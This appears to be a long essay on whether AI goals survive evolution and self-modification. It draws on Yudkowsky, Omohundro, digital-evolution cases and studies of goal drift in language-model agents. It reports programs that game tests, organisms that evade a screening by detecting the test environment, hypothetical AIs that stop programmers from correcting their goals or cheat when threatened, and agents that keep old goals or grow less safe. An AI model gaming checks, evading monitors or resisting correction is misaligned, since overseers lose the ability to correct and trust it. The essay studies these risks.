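Yudkowsky thought directed evolution was a poor use of an AI's computing power, but he knew that somebody might try it on an AI that was supposed to be Friendly, so in *Creating Friendly AI* he considered what it would do to the AI's goals. In his example, a program makes many copies of an AI, mutates them blindly, has them play chess, and breeds the next generation from the winners.

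Suppose the first AI wants to help people, and plays chess only because it believes this helps them. Its success in the tournament depends only on how well it plays. If a mutation removes the wish to help people and leaves only a wish to win, the mutant plays just as well. It may even play slightly better, because it spends no time considering why it is playing. Yudkowsky expected any set of supergoals to collapse in this way into the simplest one that produced good chess: "Win at chess."

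He expected selection to affect abilities in the same way, replacing general ways of thinking with ones that suit only chess, because the tournament poses no other problem. He also thought that with enough computing power, such as 10²⁵ operations per second, the tournament might produce a superintelligence, which would probably not be Friendly. These two expectations are hard to reconcile. Today's best chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else, so they are neither Friendly nor dangerous.

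Many people assumed that any evolved AI would want to survive and reproduce, as animals do. In his blog post *Can friendly AI evolve?*, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson asked whether anyone could evolve an intelligence without a survival instinct. One reader suggested an artificial world that rewards selfless behaviour. Jurvetson doubted this would work, because the most selfless person would consume nothing and soon die. The artificial world would therefore have to reward survival too.

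In Yudkowsky's tournament, however, the software keeps the players alive, so they don't have to do it themselves. They would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns from opponents, but not one to protect their own memory, because nothing threatens it. Even if the first AI wanted to reproduce and played chess for that reason, its descendants would only want to win. An evolved AI would therefore have a survival instinct only if its own behaviour affected its survival during the test.

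### How quickly an untested feature disappears

A feature can vanish even if selection does not oppose it. Suppose each copying of an AI has a 0.001 probability of introducing a mutation that breaks an untested feature, such as the wish to help people, and later mutations never repair it. The chance that a lineage still has the feature after n generations is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 generations and 0.7% after 5,000.

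Now suppose that the test does measure the feature, and that AIs with a broken version leave 1% fewer copies. Mutation keeps breaking working versions, and selection keeps removing broken ones. In a large population the two effects balance when the broken share is

0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 10%,

so roughly 90% of the AIs keep the feature indefinitely.

The same calculation covers features that the test rewards only slightly, or that lower the score.

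| Effect of the feature on the number of copies | Share with the feature after 1,000 generations | After 5,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 90% | 90% |
| 0.05% more | 44% | 4% |
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% fewer | 0.02% | Practically none |

The second row shows that a reward may be too small to preserve the feature. If the advantage is smaller than the rate at which mutation breaks the feature, selection slows the loss but cannot stop it. The feature is even harder to preserve in a small tournament, because luck matters more than a slight advantage. In a standard model with 100 AIs, a 1% advantage delays the complete loss of the feature from about 1,000 generations to about 3,000.

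The last row may be the most realistic, since nearly every feature uses some time or memory. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus into test tubes that contained everything needed to copy it, so the virus no longer had to infect anything. According to the blog post *Technology will destroy human nature*, its RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. Random damage at a rate of 0.001 per generation would have left an untested feature intact in 93% of lineages over that time. The virus lost its genes much faster because short strands take less time to copy, which made every unnecessary gene a disadvantage in the test tube.

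### Two conditions for keeping a feature

Yudkowsky argued that improving an AI by directed evolution preserves a feature only if the tournament includes a selection pressure for that feature. He said that self-redesign preserves a feature if it appears in the AI's description of its own design, or "self-image", because the AI can then foresee which changes would damage it.

An AI might check, before it acts, whether the action could injure somebody. Removing the check would make the AI 2% faster. In a tournament, the check survives only if breeders include tests that put people at risk and keep including them in later generations. If an AI redesigns itself and knows what the check is for, it can predict that removing the check would lead to injuries, and leave it in without an accident having to happen first.

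Yudkowsky wanted the AI to represent the check as a subgoal linked to the goal it serves, not merely to know that the check exists. An AI that valued the check for its own sake might keep the code but ignore its result, or refuse to replace the check with a better one. A tournament would likewise need tests that present different contexts, including some in which the usual behaviour is wrong. Yudkowsky did not believe that any test could contain contexts as varied as those in the real world, so he expected blind evolution to erase this kind of judgement eventually.

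The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first condition for one feature, the ability to edit code, because an agent must have it to enter the archive. The system has no comparable test for any goal.

### A tournament that might work

Yudkowsky himself worked out an exception to his argument. Blind evolution would erase a Friendly goal *eventually*, but he thought directed evolution would be blind only until the AIs were intelligent enough to examine mutations. If the first AI had a detailed picture of Friendliness, and the tests covered a reasonable range of situations, any simple mutation to its goals would probably fail at least one test. The breeders could also exclude the goal system from mutation and evolve the other components separately.

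He then accepted, for the sake of argument, his opponents' claim that AIs could become more intelligent than people only by breeding. A fairly mature Friendly AI could organise the tournament itself. It would make a hundred copies, and the copies would compete because they expected the competition to produce more capable Friendly AIs. None of them would want a winner that had lost its Friendliness, so they would screen every mutation before using it.

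Yudkowsky proposed screening mutations twice. The first screening would use a tenth of the available computing power, and the second would use all of it. The first should catch every harmful mutation by itself. If the second ever caught a mutation that the first had missed, the AIs should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament. He expected the second screening to catch about a thousand such mutations before one got past both.

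Some invented numbers show why this seemed promising. In a tournament of 100 AIs over 5,000 generations, a breakage rate of 0.001 produces about 500 harmful mutations. If each screening independently misses one in 1,000, the chance that at least one mutation gets past the first screening is 39%, but the chance that one gets past both is 0.05%. The breeders would therefore probably get a warning long before a disaster.

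He concluded that a project that took all these precautions, and bred for Friendliness instead of imitating human emotions, "would probably work out okay". He still considered this much less safe than self-redesign, and he mainly advised against using evolution at all. He worried that somebody would use it anyway, because evolutionary methods were popular among academics and an evolutionary project might have ten times the money and hardware of its rivals.

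The concession is consistent with the argument about chess. In the careful tournament, selection improves ability, but most of the protection for the goal comes from minds that know what Friendliness is for and predict how each mutation will affect it.

Three years later he no longer made this allowance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared building a Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". One way to wipe out the species, he wrote, was to build an AI whose self-modification is probabilistic and "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", meaning a goal that stays the same through every change. He gave directed evolution as an example of such self-modification.

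### One criterion, many drives

Yudkowsky gave a second reason in a reply that Jurvetson posted for him on the blog. He wrote that evolving a Friendly AI looked impossible because natural selection's single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, had "splintered" in people into hundreds of separate drives, none of which matches it exactly.

A taste for sugar shows how this happens. For most of human history, sweet food was scarce and contained energy that helped people survive, so those who liked it left more descendants. Selection therefore spread a liking for sweetness, rather than a wish for descendants that would make people eat sweet food only when it helped them reproduce. The liking persists where chocolate is plentiful and eating too much of it damages health.

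The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who summed this up by describing organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". If taste buds adjusted themselves to maximise fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Contraception separates the drive from the criterion even more clearly. In *The Moral Animal*, which Econlib (2010) quotes, the journalist Robert Wright argued that selection gave people a love of sex, and then a love of the children who resulted, but no overwhelming conscious desire to have children. This worked well until people could have sex without having children. Robin Hanson has offered a more social explanation for small families, in which energetic young people seek status by trying to save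 the world. The two explanations are compatible, since the desire for status is also a drive that selection produced.

It might seem simpler for selection to have given people one desire, for genetic fitness, and let them work out the rest. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay of 2007, Yudkowsky agreed that such a mind was possible. It would eat because it knew that starving people have no children, and it would not need to enjoy food. He gave several reasons why selection had not produced it:

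- Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about the distant future. An animal could not foresee that eating fat now would help it through the winter and let it mate in spring, but it could learn which prey tasted good.
- When our ancestors began to reason, it took only a small change for them to reason about how to get the things they already enjoyed. Replacing all those rewards with a single goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and selection is bad at large rearrangements.
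- A mind that wanted fitness would also need to know what leads to it. Biologists have worked much of this out only in the last century, and an animal that pursued fitness with mistaken ideas about it would do badly.

These reasons explain why natural selection had not yet produced people who cared only about fitness, but they do not show that it never could. Yudkowsky granted that it might do so in another billion years, which weakens the claim in his reply to Jurvetson that the problem was "intrinsic" to natural selection. Contraception may have started such a change, because it gives a reproductive advantage to people who want children for their own sake. If that desire were reliably inherited and led to 10% more children, it would take as many generations to become common as the longer wing in the earlier example, or more than a thousand years in humans.

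His two examples are also inconsistent. He expects selection in the chess tournament to reduce many goals to one, yet human evolution produced many goals from the single criterion of genetic fitness. By the reasoning about sugar, the chess players should end up liking safe kings, open lines and extra pawns, without any general wish to win. The outcome probably depends on what the minds can already think about. The first AI in the tournament understands what winning is, so a mutation can easily make winning its only goal. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could act only on simpler desires.

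The Friendly goal disappears in either case, so the inconsistency does not undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI. But the human case supports only part of that conclusion, because our ancestors never had fitness as a goal and so could not have lost it. Eric Drexler made a related point in the discussion on Jurvetson's blog, remarking that the biosphere has solved staggering design problems yet seems to have no desires, not even for its own survival. Whether human drives predict the results of AI training was disputed later.

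### Programs that passed the test

Researchers have since gathered much better evidence about how evolving populations respond to a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolving programs or simulated creatures surprised the experimenters. In many of them, the winners passed the test without doing what it was meant to select for.

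In 1994, for example, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for creatures that walked or slithered, but got tall, stiff ones that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Another group used a system called GenProg to repair a faulty program for sorting numbers. Their test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a related experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all its competitors full marks.

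Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a ship. Programs with perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

These cases show how far a test can differ from what its author wants. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked the best from 90 submissions. None of these programs lost a goal, either. Sims's creatures had no goal of walking before they evolved to fall over, and nothing suggests that falling became their goal.

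Bad tests can mislead deliberate designers too, but a programmer who repairs a sorting program knows why somebody wants sorted numbers, and would reject an empty list even if it passed the tests. GenProg used only the test score, and the people who wrote its tests had relied, without noticing, on the understanding a programmer would have.

An experiment by Charles Ofria comes closer to Yudkowsky's screened tournament. Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

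Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating in response to them, so the screening never measured their real speed. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but the rates still rose. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the screening, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

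Yudkowsky considered mutations that would pass the screening, escape notice afterwards, and help their bearers reproduce. He thought it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that enough of them would build up to cause a disaster. Ofria's organisms, which had no intelligence, accumulated comparable mutations. If a screening removes every mutation it detects, selection can act only on those it misses, and the ones that help their bearers reproduce spread. The calculation with two independent screenings is therefore too optimistic.

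Ofria's case does not refute the careful tournament, however, because his system measured only behaviour. Yudkowsky wanted intelligent AIs to examine the mutated design itself and predict its effects. A mutant that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass a behavioural test, but AIs examining its design might find the code that does the detecting.

### What a better test can repair

Breeders can often fix a test once they see how the programs have exploited it. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated animals to learn which foods were poisonous, and changed which ones were poisonous in each generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. The best animals almost completely ignored what each item was, because food and poison always alternated and an animal could get a perfect score by eating every second item. The researchers put the items in random order and the problem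 disappeared. This supports Yudkowsky's condition that a tournament needs varied contexts.

But each repair closes only the loophole that somebody has noticed. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how high a creature raised the block that had started nearest the ground. The new winners were long poles with heavy tops that kicked off the ground and fell head first, which swung the bottom block into the air. Some scored almost ten times as well as the real jumpers.

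Excluding a feature from mutation also has limits. Krcah's software could shrink and move body parts but never delete them. One swimming creature had an ancestor with a large block that later got in its way. Selection reduced the block to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it interfered least. If breeders locked an AI's goal system, the goal might likewise remain in the program while the other components evolved to bypass it. Yudkowsky recognised that blind evolution could eventually do this, and hoped that the breeders would have given up blind evolution by then.

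Some features that the test does not reward survive because they are tied to others that it does. In one experiment, digital organisms had evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the resources needed to produce the substance, most populations quickly lost the genes for it. A few populations kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment, because these genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that broke one usually broke the other. Breeders might try to tie an AI's goal to its abilities in the same way, but they would need to know how to make an AI that could not plan well unless it wanted the right things.

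Selection can also slow the decay by making organisms harder to change. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which mutation rates could themselves evolve, and they fell to zero because most mutations are harmful. At a breakage rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, 95% of lineages would keep an untested feature for 5,000 generations. But a population with so few mutations would hardly improve, and the purpose of breeding the AIs was to improve them.

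The most serious limit is that selection acts only weakly against flaws that appear in rare situations. Suppose that an AI has a flaw that appears in one situation in a million, and that breeders test each AI in 1,000 random situations. They will catch the flaw about 0.1% of the time. Even if they eliminate an AI after a single failure, sound AIs have a selective advantage of only 0.001, no greater than the rate at which mutation breaks the feature in the first example. Half the population would have the flaw after 1,000 generations, and five sixths after 5,000. Once in use, an AI that faced ten million situations would meet the dangerous one about ten times. Breeders can deliberately look for such situations only if they can imagine them.

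Adding tests also cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test. An AI whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high marks for helping people may get identical scores until one of them can award the marks itself. To tell them apart, somebody has to examine the goal directly or predict what the AI would do in an untested situation.

In his reply on Jurvetson's blog, Yudkowsky therefore called for an AI that used deductive reasoning to check that each change preserved its goal. Jurvetson answered that it was not obvious to him how friendliness would come out of self-modifying code either. The arithmetic for an untested feature also applies to such an AI. If each change, whether it comes from mutation or careful thought, has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the goal has a 37% chance of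 surviving 1,000 changes.

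## Would an AI that rewrites itself keep its goals?

The calculation for an untested feature leaves out one difference between careful thought and mutation, which is that an AI with a goal has a reason to watch for changes that would damage that goal. It chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by its present goals. Changing its goals is also an action, so it judges that the same way. It predicts that a successor with different goals would pursue those instead and that its present goals would be less well served, so it declines the change.

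The argument can be written as a rule of choice. Among the possible changes *c*, one of which is to change nothing, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

E[U(outcome) | *c*].

U is the agent's present utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. E[…| *c*] is the average of that number over everything that might happen if the agent makes change *c*. The successor's utility function matters only because it affects what the successor will do.

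Suppose an AI has the goal of preventing deaths from malaria, and estimates that its present design will prevent 100,000. One possible revision would improve its methods, leave its goal alone, and prevent an estimated 150,000 deaths. Another would make it even more capable but change its goal to proving theorems, and would prevent perhaps 1,000 deaths by accident. The AI picks the first revision because it judges both by its present goal, even though the theorem-prover would do very well by its own standard.

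Yudkowsky has often explained the argument with a story about Gandhi. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and knows that the pill would make him more likely to kill them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would later destroy the books it now wants to protect. Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to guard its utility function for this reason, whatever the function was.

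The argument gives an agent a motive to keep its goals, but not an unlimited one. If the better malaria methods came with a probability *p* of turning the AI into the theorem-prover, the revision would still be worth making as long as

150,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000 × *p* > 100,000,

which holds for any *p* below about 34%. An AI that followed the rule exactly might therefore accept a far greater risk to its goal than the 0.1% per change in the earlier calculation. It would be more careful if it expected to find a safer version of the same improvement later, because a short delay costs little and a lost goal is probably lost for good.

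### Certain of the wrong goal

In 2001 Yudkowsky presented this reasoning mainly as a danger. He imagined an AI with three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers want to remove G3. If the AI stops them, its future self will pursue all three, and the AI predicts that all three of its current supergoals will be fulfilled. If it doesn't, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, and the AI predicts that only two of the three will be fulfilled, so it stops the programmers.

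The result is the same whatever G3 is, even if the programmers wrote it by mistake. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. He protests that this is not what he meant. The AI replies that revising its goals would greatly reduce the number of copies.

An obvious fix is to give the AI a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals. In Yudkowsky's next conversation, the AI plans to rewire the programmer's brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

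His own remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about what its makers intended. He called this external reference semantics, and explained it by comparing three ways in which an AI might understand the goal of being Friendly:

- The AI pursues whatever its memory contains under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
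- The AI pursues a fixed description of Friendliness. It has no reason to tamper with the description, but it is "too stable", because it will also resist improvements by its programmers.
- The AI pursues something outside itself, which its current description may describe wrongly. If an action has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the action has an 81% chance of being Friendly.

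An AI can be designed to learn about its goal from what people tell it. Yudkowsky worked through an example in which the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly and has estimates of how reliably a programmer will comment on it. He used these probabilities to divide up 100,000 possible cases.

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
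| It is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| It is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, the AI is in one of the 9,009 cases in the middle column. The action is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the AI's estimate that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmer says nothing, the chance that the action is Friendly rises slightly, to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

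An AI that is unsure how to interpret its goal accepts correction even if obedience is not one of its goals. Suppose it has a 50% chance of choosing the right interpretation by itself and a 90% chance if it asks its programmers. Preventing them from telling it more would make it less likely to achieve its goal.

The remedy weakens as the AI becomes more certain. If it begins with a one-in-a-million doubt about the action, and the programmer is as reliable as before, his objection raises that doubt to just 0.9%. The AI will conclude that he has made one of his rare mistakes. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but if it isn't, objecting won't correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found the same limit in a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone while it is unsure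 what she wants, and that reason disappears as it becomes sure.

Yudkowsky saw other weaknesses. If the "probability" of a goal is just a number that some signal can raise or lower, the AI may end up pursuing the signal. And if an AI caught its programmers in a deliberate lie, and then in further lies supporting the first, it would have reason to doubt everything they had told it, including that they could be trusted.

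### Do minds come to have fixed goals?

The goal-preservation argument applies to an agent that has a utility function and acts on it. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko granted that such an agent would not knowingly change that function. But he had seen no evidence that other minds turn into such agents when they modify themselves.

Another reader, Richard, asked Roko for an example of a mind that was not a utility maximiser. Roko described a toy world with two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them for ever. No ranking of the two states explains this, since a program that preferred either state would stay in it. Another reader, Shane, answered that the program maximises a function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko objected that if values may attach to whole histories, every agent is trivially a utility maximiser.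 Carl, also a reader, pointed out that the standard theory, including Omohundro's, does attach values to histories. There is a good reason for this, because experiences such as pleasure take time and no snapshot of the world contains them.

Both sides have a point, and together their points weaken the argument. If a utility function can rank whole histories, then a program that collects books for a year and then burns them maximises a function that rewards exactly that sequence. It keeps this function throughout, although in the ordinary sense its goal has changed completely. The argument can yield predictions only about an agent that represents a goal and uses it to compare actions. Many minds may not work like that, and people do so only some of the time.

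Omohundro expected minds to become more consistent because inconsistent preferences can lose them money. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little for each exchange. Starting with B, it can pay to trade B for A, A for C, and C for B, ending with what it had at the start and less money. An AI that notices this has a reason to repair its preferences. It can do so by reversing any one of the three, and its choice determines whether A, B or C ranks highest. Before the repair, the AI has no single goal to preserve, and the pressure towards consistency does not determine which goal it will have afterwards.

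Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the SL4 discussions, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), however, he favoured a different view of intelligence, as an open-ended, self-organising process in which a mind's goals develop along with it. He accepted that a superintelligence with a fixed and arbitrary goal was possible, but thought we could infer little from this about how likely it was.

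Goertzel also thought people might be able to build a system that kept its goals. In a 2014 paper on a design called GOLEM, he defined a system as "steadfast" if, over a long period, it either continues to pursue its original goals or stops acting altogether. In GOLEM, one component searches for better programs to run the system, another tests how well each would serve the goal, and another installs the best one. The components that hold the goal and test the programs do not change.

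He argued informally that this would work but did not prove it. In terms of the earlier debate about self-improvement, the design has a drawback because it keeps part of the improver fixed. It also doesn't correct a goal that was wrong at the start.

### Judging a successor

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined mathematically which agents would preserve their utility functions. They found that this depends on how the agent scores the future. The scoring method would determine, for example, whether the malaria AI would replace its goal with a counter that always reads one million, after which it would do nothing.

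| How the AI scores the future | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it adopts the counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | It switches |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 100,000 | 100,000 | It has no preference, and may switch by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change | 100,000 | 0 | It keeps its goal |

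Only the agent in the last row follows the rule that Omohundro and Yudkowsky had in mind. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for this kind of agent. Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent's design, and intelligence alone does not ensure it. The result also concerns ideal agents, which always find the best action, whereas a real AI may score possible futures in the right way but predict them badly.

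An agent will find it especially hard to predict the decisions of a successor more intelligent than itself. If the agent could work out every decision in advance, it would not need the successor. The agent can only check that the successor makes decisions in a trustworthy way.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that even this check runs into a problem in logic. They considered an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. If the agent wants to build a successor that works the same way from the same axioms, it must first prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. It can't prove this from those axioms if they are consistent, even though it already relies on them itself.

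A consistent agent cannot prove in general that a successor reasoning from the same axioms will prove only true statements. This follows from a theorem published in 1955 by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a system of axioms proves "if this system proves S, then S is true", the system already proves S. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement S would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2 and that a disastrous action is safe.

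The AI can endorse a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several technical ways around parts of the problem, but considered none a complete solution.

People trust one another without proofs, and an AI that reasons with probabilities could trust its successor in the same way. But it would have to accept some chance of error at each step, and the errors would add up unless something corrected them. In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested that a community of Friendly AIs could keep copies of the original to watch for problems. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the goal, the goal would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. If the old copies caught 99% of the destructive changes and the AIs undid them, that chance would rise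 to 99%. However, the old copies would have to understand minds much more capable than their own.

### When the world turns out to be different

An agent applies its utility function to its model of the world, and an AI that becomes more intelligent will probably replace that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that the original goal may then no longer be well defined. He called this an ontological crisis, because the kinds of things a model contains are called its "ontology". The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan how to achieve its goal.

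Suppose an AI's goal is to have as many living people as possible, and its model of the world treats people as basic objects, each with one body. It then adopts a better model that contains only particles. Most arrangements of particles are clearly a living person or clearly not, but some are harder to classify, such as a patient whose brain has stopped working or a detailed computer copy of somebody's brain. The AI's old goal does not settle these cases, because it was about objects that the new model does not contain.

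de Blanc explored ways of matching the states of a new model with the states of the old one that behave most like them. If a brain copy matches "a living person" with a weight of 0.7 and "no person" with a weight of 0.3, the AI can count it as 0.7 of a person. This gives every case a value, but another method of matching would give different values, and the old goal does not specify which method to use. An AI could sincerely try to keep its goal through several such crises and end up pursuing something that its first version would have rejected. Roko raised a similar difficulty in 2008, when he objected that decision theory over a fixed set of world states does not suit a mind that soon outgrows that set.

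The argument also assumes that nobody rewards the agent for changing its goals. Yudkowsky gave an exception in a footnote to his example of the three supergoals. If an AI's goal is growth, and somebody threatens to destroy the AI unless it changes that goal, changing the goal may be rational, because a destroyed AI cannot grow. He added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

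Omohundro listed further exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. One that wants to deter attackers might give itself a real desire for revenge and let them see it, since a threat works better if the agent wants to carry it out. In each case the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. Competition could give an agent similar reasons to change its goals, even if no one makes a threat.

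### Goal drift in language-model agents

No existing system fits the argument well enough to test it directly. The closest are agents built on language models, which plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Their users usually state the goal in a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input. Researchers call it goal drift when the agent's behaviour moves away from that goal during the task.

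Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but none ordered it to switch. The researchers calculated a drift score by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

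When the goal was simply stated, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the prompt emphasised that this was the agent's only goal and included an instruction to ignore the other one, agents drifted very little. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most under the simple instruction to maximise profit. A human manager who received such emails might also conclude that the fund's owners cared about more than profit, so part of the measured drift may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

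A second test examined whether an agent would come to value a means for its own sake, like the engineer who begins to care about wing flaps. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. All the models were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for profit than at no longer buying them.

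Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one word-piece repeated to the same total length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents tended to repeat the kind of behaviour that filled their record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

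Newer models do much better at the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some models that reason at length before acting recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently made a full return.

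This matters for a lineage of self-improving systems because a more capable successor can inherit an error from a record it did not write. But the effect depends heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

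They also tested the opposite problem, whether agents would keep an old goal after being given a new one. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned at length usually adopted the new goal. The goal-preservation argument probably doesn't explain why the first two kept pursuing profit, although their behaviour resembles the resistance to correction that Yudkowsky feared. They may not have noticed the new prompt, or may have copied their earlier behaviour.

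An agent can also depart from its instructions because its training gave it other values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in each run, with ten runs per experiment. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and comments in the code contained arguments for the other value. When the instruction favoured speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was violating it in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly drifted.

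The agents did not all lean the same way. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke an instruction to protect users' privacy. Saebo and colleagues admit that their instructions were somewhat contrived, because each one had to force a choice between two options.

It is hard to say which of GPT-5 mini's goals was drifting. It lost its goal within nine tasks if we count the system prompt as that goal, but it acted more and more on a preference for security acquired in training, which we could also count as its goal. The goal-preservation argument depends on knowing definitely what the agent wants now, and nobody knows that for these systems. Arike and colleagues also note evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

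### Agents that change themselves

In all these experiments the agent itself stayed the same, and only its record grew longer. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that alter their own components. One was a coding agent that spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and writing down strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its new notes available. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining cases with notes, about a quarter of the total, it neither refused nor succeeded.

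Nobody had tried to make the agent less safe, and its underlying model had not changed. Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in models that trained themselves on problems of their own making. The researchers measured the safety of two such models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and it tended downwards throughout.

Researchers also gave several leading models records of past work in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. For example, a customer-service agent might see that customers who got refunds were happy and start offering refunds nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business, pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve.

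Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, ran each self-modifying agent alongside an otherwise identical one that could not modify itself, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change caused a particular failure. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and financial and medical records. Each self-modifying agent could rewrite either its standing instructions, its memory management, or its tools. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both agents in each pair new tasks that they could complete safely.

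The self-modifying agents completed 47% of the new tasks, compared with 36% for the unchanged ones. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents never did. The researchers had searched for tasks in which only the modified agent failed, so these test results don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the modified agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). That gap is smaller but still clear, though the search may have widened it too.

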